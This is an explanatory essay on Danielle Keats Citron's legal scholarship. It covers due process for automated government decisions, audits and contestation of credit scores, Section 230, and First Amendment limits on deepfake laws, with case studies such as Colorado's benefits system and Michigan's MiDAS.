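# Danielle Keats Citron on technological due process, scoring systems and deepfakes

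## Who Danielle Citron is and the legal ideas her work rests on

Danielle Keats Citron is an American law professor at the University of Virginia who writes about how computing affects privacy, free expression and civil rights. Since 2008, part of her work has examined what people can do when software makes a wrong decision about them or when someone uses software to fabricate a recording of them.

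Citron makes most of her argument in three articles. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), she argued that government agencies had handed decisions about individuals to software without the safeguards that administrative law requires, and she proposed new ones. In "The Scored Society" (2014), she and Frank Pasquale, also a law professor, examined scoring systems, which use data about a person to produce a number or rank that predicts their behaviour or risk. In "Deep Fakes" (2019), she and the law professor Robert Chesney wrote about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made with machine learning, of real people saying or doing things they didn't say or do.

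The victims in these articles were all harmed through a computer system. They cannot see how the harm came about, and they can find nobody who has to answer for it. One has lost her welfare benefits, another has a bad credit score, and a third has found a fake sex video of herself.

### Career and public work

Citron earned her law degree at Fordham University in 1994 and taught at the University of Maryland from 2004 to 2019, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Danielle Citron*, so the first two articles date from her Maryland years. She moved to Boston University in 2019. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation funds pioneering law professor and preeminent public intellectual* (2020) announced her arrival at Virginia that December. She is the first director of Virginia's LawTech Center. When the center launched, the University of Virginia School of Law said its possible topics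 included the legal responsibilities of online platforms and the algorithms that courts use in criminal sentencing.

The MacArthur Foundation gave Citron a fellowship in 2019, mainly for her work on online harassment. Its citation focuses on her book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014) and her argument that harassment of women online violates their civil rights, much as sexual harassment at work does. She was also interested in automated government. When she joined Boston University School of Law, the school's *Danielle Citron Joins BU Law* listed deepfakes and the "legitimacy crisis" that automation creates for agencies among her current projects.

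Citron has campaigned mostly through the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit of which she is vice president. Its president, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, told the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) how it started. In 2012 a Florida graduate student named Holly Jacobs came to Franks's office. A former partner had posted intimate photographs of Jacobs on pornography sites and sent them to her family and students, and the lawyers, policy makers and police she approached all told her that this broke no law. Franks introduced Jacobs to Citron, and the next year they formed the Initiative, naming it after Citron's 2009 article "Cyber Civil Rights". By Franks's account, only three states had criminal penalties for such abuse when the group began, and all 50 had them by 2025. It is hard to say how much of that change the Initiative caused, but Citron helped the Maryland legislator Jon Cardin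 draft the bill that the state passed in 2014.

She has also advised the companies she writes about. According to *Danielle Citron*, her faculty profile at the University of Virginia School of Law, she advised Twitter from 2009 to 2022, served on a Facebook task force on intimate images from 2018 to 2021, and has advised TikTok. She also testified to Congress twice in 2019, according to the profile, on deepfakes and on the Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230 (explained below).

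### Which AI risks she writes about

Citron's publication list, which runs to 2026, shows two broad concerns. One is harm to identifiable people from intimate images, stalking, data breaches, surveillance of students and unfair scores. The other, which has become more prominent recently, is harm to democratic institutions. "The Automated Administrative State" (2021, with Ryan Calo) is subtitled "A Crisis of Legitimacy", "Digital Authoritarianism" followed in 2025, and "Digital Ethnonationalism" is forthcoming. "Deep Fakes" fits both concerns, since its subtitle names privacy, democracy and national security.

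No title on the list is about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) or the loss of human control over AI, but that is not evidence of what Citron thinks about either subject.

### Procedural due process

Most of Citron's proposals adapt an old body of American constitutional law.

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Procedural due process is the part of this guarantee that concerns *how* government acts. Even when a state is entitled to cut off a benefit or revoke a licence, it must usually tell the person first and hear their response. GPO's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the annotated Constitution from the US Government Publishing Office, lists the core requirements as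 notice, a hearing and an impartial tribunal.

Notice must tell people what the government proposes to do and what they must do to prevent it, and a letter that never arrives may not be enough. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), a state was about to sell a man's property over unpaid tax when the post office returned its certified letter unclaimed. The Supreme Court held that the state should have taken further reasonable steps to reach him. A hearing must come at a meaningful time, and the person must be able to learn the other side's claims and respond to them. To assess impartiality, courts have traditionally looked for ties between the hearing officer and the parties. Citron pointed out in *Technological Due Process* that this approach misses officers who have no stake in the case but assume that the computer is right.

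How much procedure a person gets depends on the case. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts have weighed these things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguard would cost.

In *Mathews*, the Court applied the test to George Eldridge's disability benefits and decided that a hearing after benefits stopped, with full back pay for those who won, was enough. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing *before* a state stopped welfare payments, because the recipients lived at the edge of subsistence and might lose food and shelter while they waited. The Court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and that someone who lost them could still apply for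 welfare. It also thought that disability decisions usually relied on routine evaluation of data, where mistakes were less likely, and that prior hearings for everyone would be expensive.

This reasoning causes trouble when software makes the decision. Suppose a faulty program costs a claimant $3,000 a year, and an expert would charge $50,000 to work out what the program did. For that claimant's case alone, the expert doesn't seem worth the money. But if the same fault has hit a thousand people, the yearly loss is $3 million, far more than the expert's fee. Citron argued that the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to comparing a high fixed cost with a benefit that builds up over many cases. The opinion does leave some room for a reply. GPO's chapter quotes the Court as saying that due process rules follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases", which would seem to let a judge count the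 other 999 claimants. But a judge hearing one claimant's case may not know about the others.

An agency with an automated system might want to rely on an exception that lets government skip the hearing when the grounds for its action are so routine that error is very unlikely. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), a state automatically suspended a driver's licence after a set number of convictions, and the Court required no prior hearing because there was no factual dispute to resolve. That makes sense when courts have already established the convictions, but much less sense when a program works from disputed or badly matched records, even if its calculations are mechanical.

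### Decisions about one person and rules for everyone

The government does not owe a hearing to everyone it affects. American administrative law distinguishes adjudication, in which an agency decides one person's case on its own facts, from rulemaking, in which an agency sets a general rule. Two Supreme Court cases about property tax in Denver are the standard examples.

In the first, the city had paved a street and wanted the neighbouring landowners to pay, each according to how much his lot benefited. It published a notice inviting written objections within thirty days. The owners sent in many, including that the city was charging some lots more than they had gained, that the contractor had not finished the job, and that the whole assessment was "outrageously large". The city council then met without telling them and confirmed the charges. It stated in its resolution that nobody had objected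 to how the cost was divided, although the owners' third objection did. Colorado law did not let them raise these objections again in court.

In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), Justice Moody held for the Court that an assessment charging property owners for paving a street was void because inviting written complaints was not enough. The owners were entitled to a hearing where they could support their claims "by argument however brief" and, if necessary, by informal proof. He also held that the city could decide to pave the street without a hearing, provided that the owners got one on their individual charges.

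The second case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), arose when state boards ordered a 40 per cent increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. A company that owned real estate there complained that nobody had given it a chance to speak, and it lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion. He said that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable for each of them to have a direct voice in adopting it. Their protection is their political power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people, each exceptionally affected and on individual grounds.

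Political control over rules made by unelected federal agencies is fairly remote, so Congress passed a statute that usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. Exceptions include statements of policy and interpretations of existing rules.

So a person facing an official decision ought to have either a chance to argue her own case or a rule that the public had a chance to argue about. Software can leave her with neither. Suppose a regulation gives a benefit to people who work "20 hours or more" a week, and a programmer types "more than 20". Everyone who works exactly 20 hours is now ineligible. The programmer has in effect made a new rule without publication or comment, and each person affected sees only an individual refusal. Citron's central observation in her 2008 article is that software merges rulemaking with adjudication in this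 way.

### Why due process binds agencies and not companies

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what a "State" may do, and courts have read that word literally. Lawyers call the result the state action doctrine. The Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that the amendment "erects no shield against merely private conduct". A benefits agency that cuts someone off owes her due process, but a bank that refuses her a loan because of a score does not, even if the refusal harms her more.

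The line between state and private action is not always clear, and the Court has admitted that it has no formula for drawing it. It held that a private restaurant was bound by the Constitution when it leased space in a parking building that a city owned and ran. GPO's chapter describes two cases that show how much an official's participation can matter. A warehouse that sold a customer's stored goods over unpaid fees was not a state actor, even though state law authorised the sale, but a creditor who got state officials to help seize a debtor's property was. By the same logic, an agency that itself takes away a benefit is still bound by due process even if it bought its software from a contractor.

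The Court has defended the doctrine as preserving an area of individual freedom and keeping the state from being blamed for what others do. But it leaves a gap that only legislation can fill. Congress can do this, as it did when it used its power over commerce to ban racial discrimination by private hotels and restaurants in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Anyone who wants notice and a hearing from a private scoring company likewise has to get a statute passed.

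### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, already covers harmful material online, and it mostly favours the companies. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network, though she could have sued a newspaper that printed the same words as a letter to the editor.

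An early case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), shows how far Section 230 reaches. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran got a flood of abusive and threatening calls. He complained to the company repeatedly, then sued, arguing that it had been too slow to take the posts down and to stop new ones. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his suit even though the company knew about the posts. Zeran never found out who had written them, so in practice nobody was held responsible.

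The statute also protects services that remove material in good faith. Congress passed it partly so that companies would not face liability for trying to moderate. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims, content that the service helped to create or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. Citron has written about reforming Section 230 for years, in articles that include a 2017 piece with Benjamin Wittes on denying the immunity to "Bad Samaritans" and "How To Reform Section 230" in 2023.

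### Why the First Amendment limits bans on false speech

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents a simple ban on fabricated video. Like the due process clauses, it restrains government, so a platform can delete a fake video without raising a constitutional question, but a law against making one has to meet the courts' First Amendment standards.

The restraint also applies to private lawsuits. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner sued over errors in a newspaper advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court treated a state court's use of libel law as state action. It held that public officials cannot win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices protected some false statements because they worried that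 people who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet about things that were true.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court applied similar thinking to a deliberate lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal statute. Six justices voted to strike the statute down. Four of them rejected the idea that falsity alone takes speech outside the First Amendment, and the other two thought a narrower law might achieve the same purpose. The following year, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes people who lie about military honours to get money, property or some other tangible benefit.

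The law can therefore punish lies that do identifiable damage, as it long has with fraud, perjury and defamation, but it can seldom punish a statement just for being untrue. A ban on every fabricated video of a real person would probably fail in court because it would also cover satire and historical film. A ban on using fabricated video to defraud a bank would have a much better chance of being upheld. Citron has worked within these limits for most of her career, and the MacArthur Foundation singled out the clear distinctions she draws to fit criminal penalties and privacy claims within the First Amendment.

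## Automated government decisions and how to keep them open to challenge

### How Colorado's benefits system failed

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, software that worked out who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). A private vendor, EDS, built its logic engine, and state programmers wrote the eligibility rules into the engine's tables. Before the launch, the state had tried the system in a few counties for twenty days.

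Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's automated benefits system between its launch and April 2007. She relied on the state's notes on its corrections, which she obtained through an open-records request. Under one of these rules, patients with breast or cervical cancer lost Medicaid because of income and asset limits that appeared in no law. Newspapers reported the mistake, but the state still took about two years to fix it. About 2.93% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, compared with 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%.

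Much of the trouble came from translating law into code. Welfare law is full of exceptions, and a programmer has to turn each one into exact conditions. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer who codes the three-month limit but leaves out the exceptions changes the law for everyone they cover. A menu can also change the law by leaving out an option. In 2005 Florida took benefit applications only online. State law allowed relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the form had no option for this, and caseworkers could not override it.

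Citron uses a hypothetical case to show how this affects a person. A sixty-year-old woman in Colorado loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house, and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless because a stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home doesn't disqualify her, and that status could increase her food stamps. Her caseworker enters the facts, but the software classes her as not homeless. The caseworker may have recorded the stay wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The result may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that the real system included for caseworkers although no federal or state policy called for it. The system kept no audit trail, so neither she nor the caseworker can find out the cause. She needed a hearing if the facts were wrong, and the public should have had a chance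 to comment on the rule if that was wrong.

### Why the human reviewers didn't catch the errors

Colorado's software only recommended decisions, which a caseworker had to finalise. California and Texas also had people finalise the software's decisions, with similar results. Auditors in Texas ran six food stamp test cases in 2007 and got wrong answers in four. A class action in California alleged that more than 5,000 people lost Medicaid for missing an annual renewal that no law required.

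Citron blames automation bias. She cites research, some of it on aircraft crews, in which people stopped looking for evidence against a computer's answer and relied on it even when they suspected a malfunction. She reports no experiment on caseworkers, so she is inferring that the same thing happened in benefits offices. Some of Colorado's caseworkers, however, knew the system was wrong and lacked the power to correct it. They typed in fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

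The federal government's No Fly list also had human reviewers. Software compared passengers' names with a list of suspected terrorists, and officials checked the matches. Citron writes that errors caused about 1,500 travellers a week to be mislabelled as terrorists, but the government spokeswoman cited in her footnote 173 said that 1,500 people a week *applied for redress*, claiming to be on a watch list by mistake. Some applicants may have been wrong, and some mislabelled travellers may never have applied. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, provided a firmer figure. It found that more than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent to the Terrorist Screening Center between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. One airline pilot said that officials had detained him about 80 times in a year. The government would not tell travellers whether they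 were on the list, so they had little to contest.

### The steps Citron proposed

Citron set out what an agency should do instead, starting before it buys any software.

1. Decide whether to automate at all. Software suits a fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, and does not suit a standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed. If a law says that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead special circumstances, a person should decide.
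2. Build in audit trails. The system should record every rule it applied, every fact it used and who entered that fact, so that the agency can tell people the actual reasons for a decision.
3. Prepare the hearing officers. Agencies should train them about automation bias and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Citron cites studies in which both measures made people more careful.
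4. Publish the source code, the instructions that programmers write. The federal government could make this a condition of paying for state systems. Citron allows exceptions for security programs such as the No Fly list.
5. Test the system against made-up cases. Independent policy experts should write both ordinary and strange ones and work out the right answers in advance. The agency should run them before launch, during the rollout and whenever policy changes, and should refuse software that fails.
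6. Set up review boards through which the public, including people who depend on the benefits, can comment on the design and the testing.
7. Consider leaving out any policy that never went through public rulemaking, such as an agency's informal interpretation of its own rules.

In the homeless woman's case, an audit trail might have shown that her stay with a relative ruled her out, and she could have responded by citing the 90-day rule. A good set of test cases would have included someone like her, and the agency would have found the mistake before she applied.

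The fourth step has met resistance. When someone asked Texas for the data model behind its benefits system, the state's attorney general agreed with the agency that releasing it would expose confidential information about clients. Citron answers that a program's rules and logic contain no personal details. She concedes that a vendor might have a better argument under the trade secrets exemption.

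### When an expert is worth the money

Without an audit trail, a claimant may need an expert to work out what the software did, and a judge who applies the *Mathews* test to her case alone will probably find the expert too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that she lost a $2,000 benefit and the review costs $50,000. If the review leads to a fix that prevents 2,400 such errors, it saves $4.8 million and covers its cost after the first 25. The expert might find nothing, but even a 2% chance of finding a fault that large would be worth $96,000 on average.

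In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to give nine suspended pupils full evidentiary hearings, partly because schools would then have had to pay for a hearing at every later suspension. Citron explains that automated systems have a different cost structure, because a program repaired once can be used in later cases at almost no extra cost. She wants courts to count the benefit to those later cases, discounted to its present value. Courts would still need to estimate how many other people a fault in the program had affected, and an agency without audit trails or test results may be unable to supply the data.

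An agency could also argue that a programming error is an accident, for which the victim can sue afterwards. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), after prison staff carelessly lost a prisoner's mail-order materials. It reasoned that no hearing could have prevented a random mistake. Citron replies that programming errors are common and predictable, and that an agency has time to guard against them before it cuts off anyone's benefits. She relies on *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), where a mental hospital should have foreseen that some patients would be unable to consent to their own admission. Her reply is strongest against an agency like Colorado's, which had already seen its system fail.

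### What happened in court

Several later lawsuits tested these ideas. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe what the lawyers turned up.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm, instead of nurses, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should get. The algorithm sorted people into tiers, and it counted a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems, so that person could get less help. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of clients who had lost an average of 43% of their care. He told Calo and Citron that he had drawn on "Technological Due Process" in writing his complaint. At trial he asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to work through one client's case by hand, and Fries found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed.

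A federal judge barred Arkansas from automating these decisions until it could explain them. In 2018 a state judge stopped the system because the agency hadn't said, when it asked for public comments on its new rule, that software would replace the nurses' judgement. The agency then tried to bring the system back with an "emergency" rule, and the judge held it in contempt. De Liban had won on both parts of Citron's argument, the individual's right to an explanation and the public's right to comment.

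Idaho built its own tool for setting home care budgets. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked why its clients' care had been cut, the state called the formula a trade secret, and the ACLU sued. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the state agency had built the tool on poor data, with more than 18% of the records incomplete or not believable, and had known that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money. The court held that the unreliable tool and the unexplained notices each violated due process. It called for regular testing and a robust appeals process, much as Citron had.

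The Houston teachers' case gave Citron's position less support. The school district rated teachers with a vendor's secret formula, based on their pupils' test scores, and used the ratings to push some of them out. In 2017 a federal judge agreed with the teachers' union that this denied them due process, because they couldn't replicate or challenge their scores. But the judge thought the right remedy was to drop the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", so the vendor didn't have to open its code. The judge also rejected the separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all, because a formula that is right only a little more than half the time can meet the loose constitutional standard for that claim.

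Michigan's system did the most damage. From October 2013 its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find fraud. One of its methods averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, the formula credited her with earning $500 every week, including the weeks when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. The agency demanded penalties of 400% and took money from wages, tax refunds and bank accounts. It accused at least 34,000 people in two years. Calo and Citron give error rates of 93%, 90% and 85% in different places without reconciling them. Their lowest figure is 64%, the share of determinations that the agency reversed after its own review. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review every MiDAS fraud finding and to stop collecting on them. By then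 some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

Litigation helped people on the No Fly list the least. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge ruled for thirteen citizens, ordering the government to create a fairer procedure and to tell them whether they were on the list. Seven years later, Calo and Citron wrote that the government still wouldn't explain why anyone was on it.

### Whether the steps work for newer software

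Colorado's system applied rules that people had written and an expert could in principle read. De Liban did something similar in Arkansas by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. Machine learning is harder to read because the program derives its own patterns from examples. Waldman's *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019) describes a program that researchers had trained to tell wolves from dogs, but its answers depended on whether there was snow in the picture. Reading the source code would not have exposed this, because the code would have shown only how the program was trained.

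Joshua Kroll and colleagues made a related argument in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017). They held that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They preferred proof of "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency applied the same procedure to everyone. For example, an agency could lodge a cryptographically sealed copy of its program in advance and later prove that it had used that copy, without revealing the contents. This would catch an official who secretly changed the program for one applicant, but it wouldn't stop an agency from applying a bad program to everyone.

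Citron's test cases still work best after the change, because a tester only needs to compare answers. But they address only part of Waldman's criticism. He argues that companies distort procedural safeguards, such as audits and checklists, to serve their own interests, and he wants independent examiners to test systems against substantive standards such as equality. Citron's testers would also be independent, but they would mainly check whether the software follows the agency's policy, so software that follows an unfair policy could pass.

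Human review looks weaker than many lawmakers assume. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. He also warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable. His findings fit what happened in Colorado, Texas and California, and suggest that the training Citron proposed for hearing officers can only supplement testing.

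Language models weaken the first step of Citron's argument. In 2008 she wrote that software "predetermines an outcome for a set of facts" and therefore cannot exercise discretion. A language model can read a letter pleading special circumstances that no programmer anticipated, and it may answer the same letter differently on different days, so discretionary decisions are no longer technically impossible to automate. Whether an agency *should* automate them is a separate question, on which her argument about reasons still has force. Critics of government AI also object that it cannot give reasons in the way democracy requires, as *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) notes. A language model will readily write a justification, but the text may not describe what produced the decision. Citron had pointed out that courts judge an agency on the grounds it relied on and don't accept reasons it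 supplies afterwards.

### From fair procedures to the case for having agencies

By 2021 Citron thought that her earlier proposals, though still worth adopting, did not go deep enough. American legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undermines this justification when it buys a system that its own officials can't explain or adjust. Even perfect notices and hearings would not restore the missing expertise. They don't want to abolish agencies, and they blame much of the rush to automate on legislatures that underfund them. They judge a technology by whether it adds to an agency's knowledge and responsiveness. They would be more favorable to software that helps officials model a policy's effects but leaves the decision to them.

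Their evidence, as they acknowledge, comes mostly from state agencies that ended up in court, so it can't show how often automation goes well. The law professor Cary Coglianese is more hopeful. He thinks algorithms could make more accurate decisions and might carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully than people do, and he worries more about a loss of empathy. MiDAS gives little support to his hope for accuracy, but it does not refute a claim about what better systems could do.

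Citron has also written about the data these systems use. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming an existing technology office, and its staff soon gained access to federal databases of tax, payment and personnel records. Citron (2025), in *DOGE Betrays Foundational Commitments of the Privacy Act of 1974*, called this access an egregious violation of the Privacy Act. That law generally lets an agency share a person's records outside the agency only with the person's written consent or for a purpose compatible with the reason it collected them. Citron wrote in the first weeks, when much about the access was unclear, and several of her points are questions about what DOGE might do. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) later described an executive order against "information silos" and reports of a planned central database. Pooled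 records would make it easier to run matching programs like the No Fly list and MiDAS, so limits on sharing can prevent some wrong decisions before anyone needs a hearing.

Federal rules on agency AI include parts of her 2008 list. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal effects on people. It requires agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but the systems in Colorado, Arkansas, Idaho and Michigan belonged to states.

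## Scoring systems, how to test them and how to contest a score

### How a credit score is made

A lender can't know whether a stranger will repay a loan, but it can look at what happened with similar borrowers. Companies that produce credit scores take the records of many past borrowers, mark the ones who fell badly behind, and look for facts that were more common among them, such as missed payments or credit cards close to their limits. They give each fact a weight. For a new applicant, the software adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a score. The best-known American score, devised in 1956 by Fair, Isaac & Co. (now FICO), runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk.

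In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) divide scoring into four stages: gathering the data, calculating the score, sending it to a decision-maker such as a bank or an employer, and using it. They wanted people to have rights at every stage. Their case study for scoring in general was credit, where the data come from credit bureaus, companies that collect reports on people from banks, card issuers and debt collectors. By 2014, job applicants and released prisoners were also being scored.

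A few points on a credit score can change which loans a borrower is offered. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, announced that a loan would count as a "prime" investment only if the borrower had a score of at least 660. Borrowers below that got subprime offers.

### Secrecy, arbitrary results and disparate impact

Nobody outside the scoring companies could audit their formulas. FICO published the relative weight of some broad categories, but a borrower couldn't find out whether using 25% of her credit limit was better or worse than using 15%. Even the average and median scores were secret.

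Citron and Pasquale also thought the scores were arbitrary. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. Someone with a score of 640 at one bureau and 690 at another could be subprime or prime depending on which bureau the lender asked. Citron and Pasquale blame arbitrary assessment, but the gap could come from the formulas or from the records, because lenders don't all report to every bureau. One of their own footnotes cites a 2006 *BusinessWeek* article reporting that about 70% of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted VantageScore, a formula they share. This suggests that most of the gap comes from the records, and that a regulator who tested only the formulas would miss it.

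Their other example of arbitrariness is weaker. A homeowner reportedly lost 40 points after asking his mortgage company to prove that it owned his loan. The story comes from a finance blog, and they admit that a reader could dismiss any single case as an outlier.

The third complaint is disparate impact, a markedly worse effect on a protected group, intended or not. Suppose a formula gives migratory workers a low score. If most of them belong to racial minorities, the formula will hurt minorities even if its designers never thought about race. Citron and Pasquale cite a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs said the insurer Allstate's use of credit scores had led to discrimination against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Allstate settled for millions of dollars and let the plaintiffs' experts critique and refine its future scoring models. The settlement doesn't prove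 the claim, though, and the article gives no figure for how far credit scores differ between racial groups. Citron and Pasquale say they would need the code and the programmers' notes to know for sure.

They also point out that a score can help cause the outcome it predicts. A borrower with a low score pays a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default, and the default then goes into the data as neutral evidence about people like her.

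### What borrowers could already correct

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people inspect their credit history, demand corrections, and add a note if a dispute can't be resolved. In return, the credit reporting industry got immunity from defamation suits. A 2003 law required bureaus to disclose the score itself for a capped fee, along with four "key factors" behind it. These were phrases like "too many revolving accounts", which also appeared for people with high scores. Bureaus didn't have to say how much each factor counted.

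The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored. Citron and Pasquale found few lawsuits under the act, probably because a case usually costs more than the borrower could win.

A borrower could correct a record of a debt that wasn't hers, but she couldn't see or contest how the company calculated her score from her debts.

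### How a regulator would test a score

The Constitution doesn't require private scoring companies to give anyone due process, so Citron and Pasquale needed another legal basis. They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it does consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. As a precedent they cite the FTC's 2008 case against CompuCredit, a card company that had lowered people's credit for using their cards to pay for things like marriage counselling and tyre repairs. The FTC would proceed as follows:

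1. Get the datasets, the source code and the programmers' notes, which explain why they included each variable.
2. Run made-up cases through the system, as Citron had proposed for agencies. A tester could submit two files that differ only in the applicant's occupation, for example, and compare the scores.
3. Look for patterns tied to race, nationality, sex or sexual orientation.
4. Issue an assessment of the system's disparate impact, arbitrary results, mistakes about people and privacy harms, with measures to reduce them.
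5. Repeat the audit biannually, or more often for a company with a bad record.

For scores used in employment, insurance and health care, they went further and proposed licensing. The licensing body could bar certain data from affecting anyone's score, such as the lists data brokers were selling of rape victims, AIDS patients and parents whose child had died in a car crash. Most of this would need new legislation, which they did not expect Congress to pass soon.

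### How a person would contest a score

The procedure for individuals starts with the data.

1. Inspect the data and its sources, and dispute errors. This right would apply to any firm with data on more than 2,000 people, including brokers outside the 1970 act.
2. Receive a notice whenever the company sends the score or the data to someone else.
3. Get an explanation drawn from an audit trail, which would record the correlations and inferences behind the score.
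4. Challenge a wrong inference. If the formula is a trade secret, a neutral expert could examine it in confidence.
5. Use interactive modelling, software that shows how the score would move if a fact changed.

Citron and Pasquale illustrate the last step with a woman whose bill is 30 days overdue. She could pay it now with an expensive payday loan, or pay it in 40 days out of overtime wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bill is $400, her score is 668, and her bank gives its better mortgage rate to anyone with at least 660. The payday lender charges $15 per $100 for each two weeks, so she would need three terms, costing $180. She tries some dates:

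| What she does | Cost of borrowing | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the payday loan and pays today | $180 | 668 |
| Pays in 29 days, when the bill is 59 days late | $0 | 663 |
| Pays in 40 days, when the bill is 70 days late | $0 | 612 |

She learns that a large drop comes between day 59 and day 70. If she tries day 60 and finds the drop there, she knows that working her overtime 11 days faster would save both the better rate and the $180, which she could not have learned from any list of "key factors".

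But she doesn't learn whether people who pay on day 61 default more often than people who pay on day 59. If the formula also takes off 30 points for her occupation, she will find out only if the company lets her change that field. She sees only her own results, so checking whether the formula treats women worse than men takes a regulator with many people's files.

The prediction may also go out of date. A default might count for less in a year of mass foreclosures, so Citron and Pasquale suggest running her choices through the versions of the software used on, say, three past dates. If paying late would have lowered her score by 56 points on one date, 35 on another and 12 on the third, she has a range to plan with, though the actual drop may fall outside it.

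Canada already offered would-be immigrants something similar. They could enter their details in an online test and see how many points they would gain by learning French or earning a graduate degree. Some people over sixty could not earn enough points whatever they did, which is discouraging but useful to know before applying.

### Objections and replies

Scoring companies say that disclosure would destroy their trade secrets. Citron and Pasquale reply that neutral experts can keep a secret, and that lenders would go on improving their scores anyway because they want to avoid defaults. They think a company's real advantage is the amount of data it holds. They find little evidence that openness would reduce innovation, though they offer little to show that it wouldn't. As a fallback, they would put the burden of proof on the companies. A company that can show that publishing its formula would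 do harm could keep it from the public, but not from the FTC.

The companies also warn that people would game a public formula. If everyone knew that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would arrange to have four, and the number would stop predicting anything. The article concedes this but replies that most of what goes into a credit score is hard to fake, unlike the links that people create to fool a search engine. That reply is convincing for payment history, since someone who "games" it by paying her bills on time is doing what the lender wants, but less so for incidental facts like the number of accounts.

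Tests for bias could also make scores less accurate. If a regulator removes a variable that predicts default but also correlates with race, lenders will misjudge more applicants and may charge everyone more. Citron and Pasquale's point about self-fulfilling scores partly answers this objection, because some of the accuracy comes from defaults caused by the high interest rates that low scores bring. Nobody can say how much without the access Citron and Pasquale ask for.

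In "The Scored Society," Citron and Pasquale don't estimate what audits of scoring systems would cost, although one audit can help everyone the system scores, just as one expert review of a benefits program can help everyone in the program.

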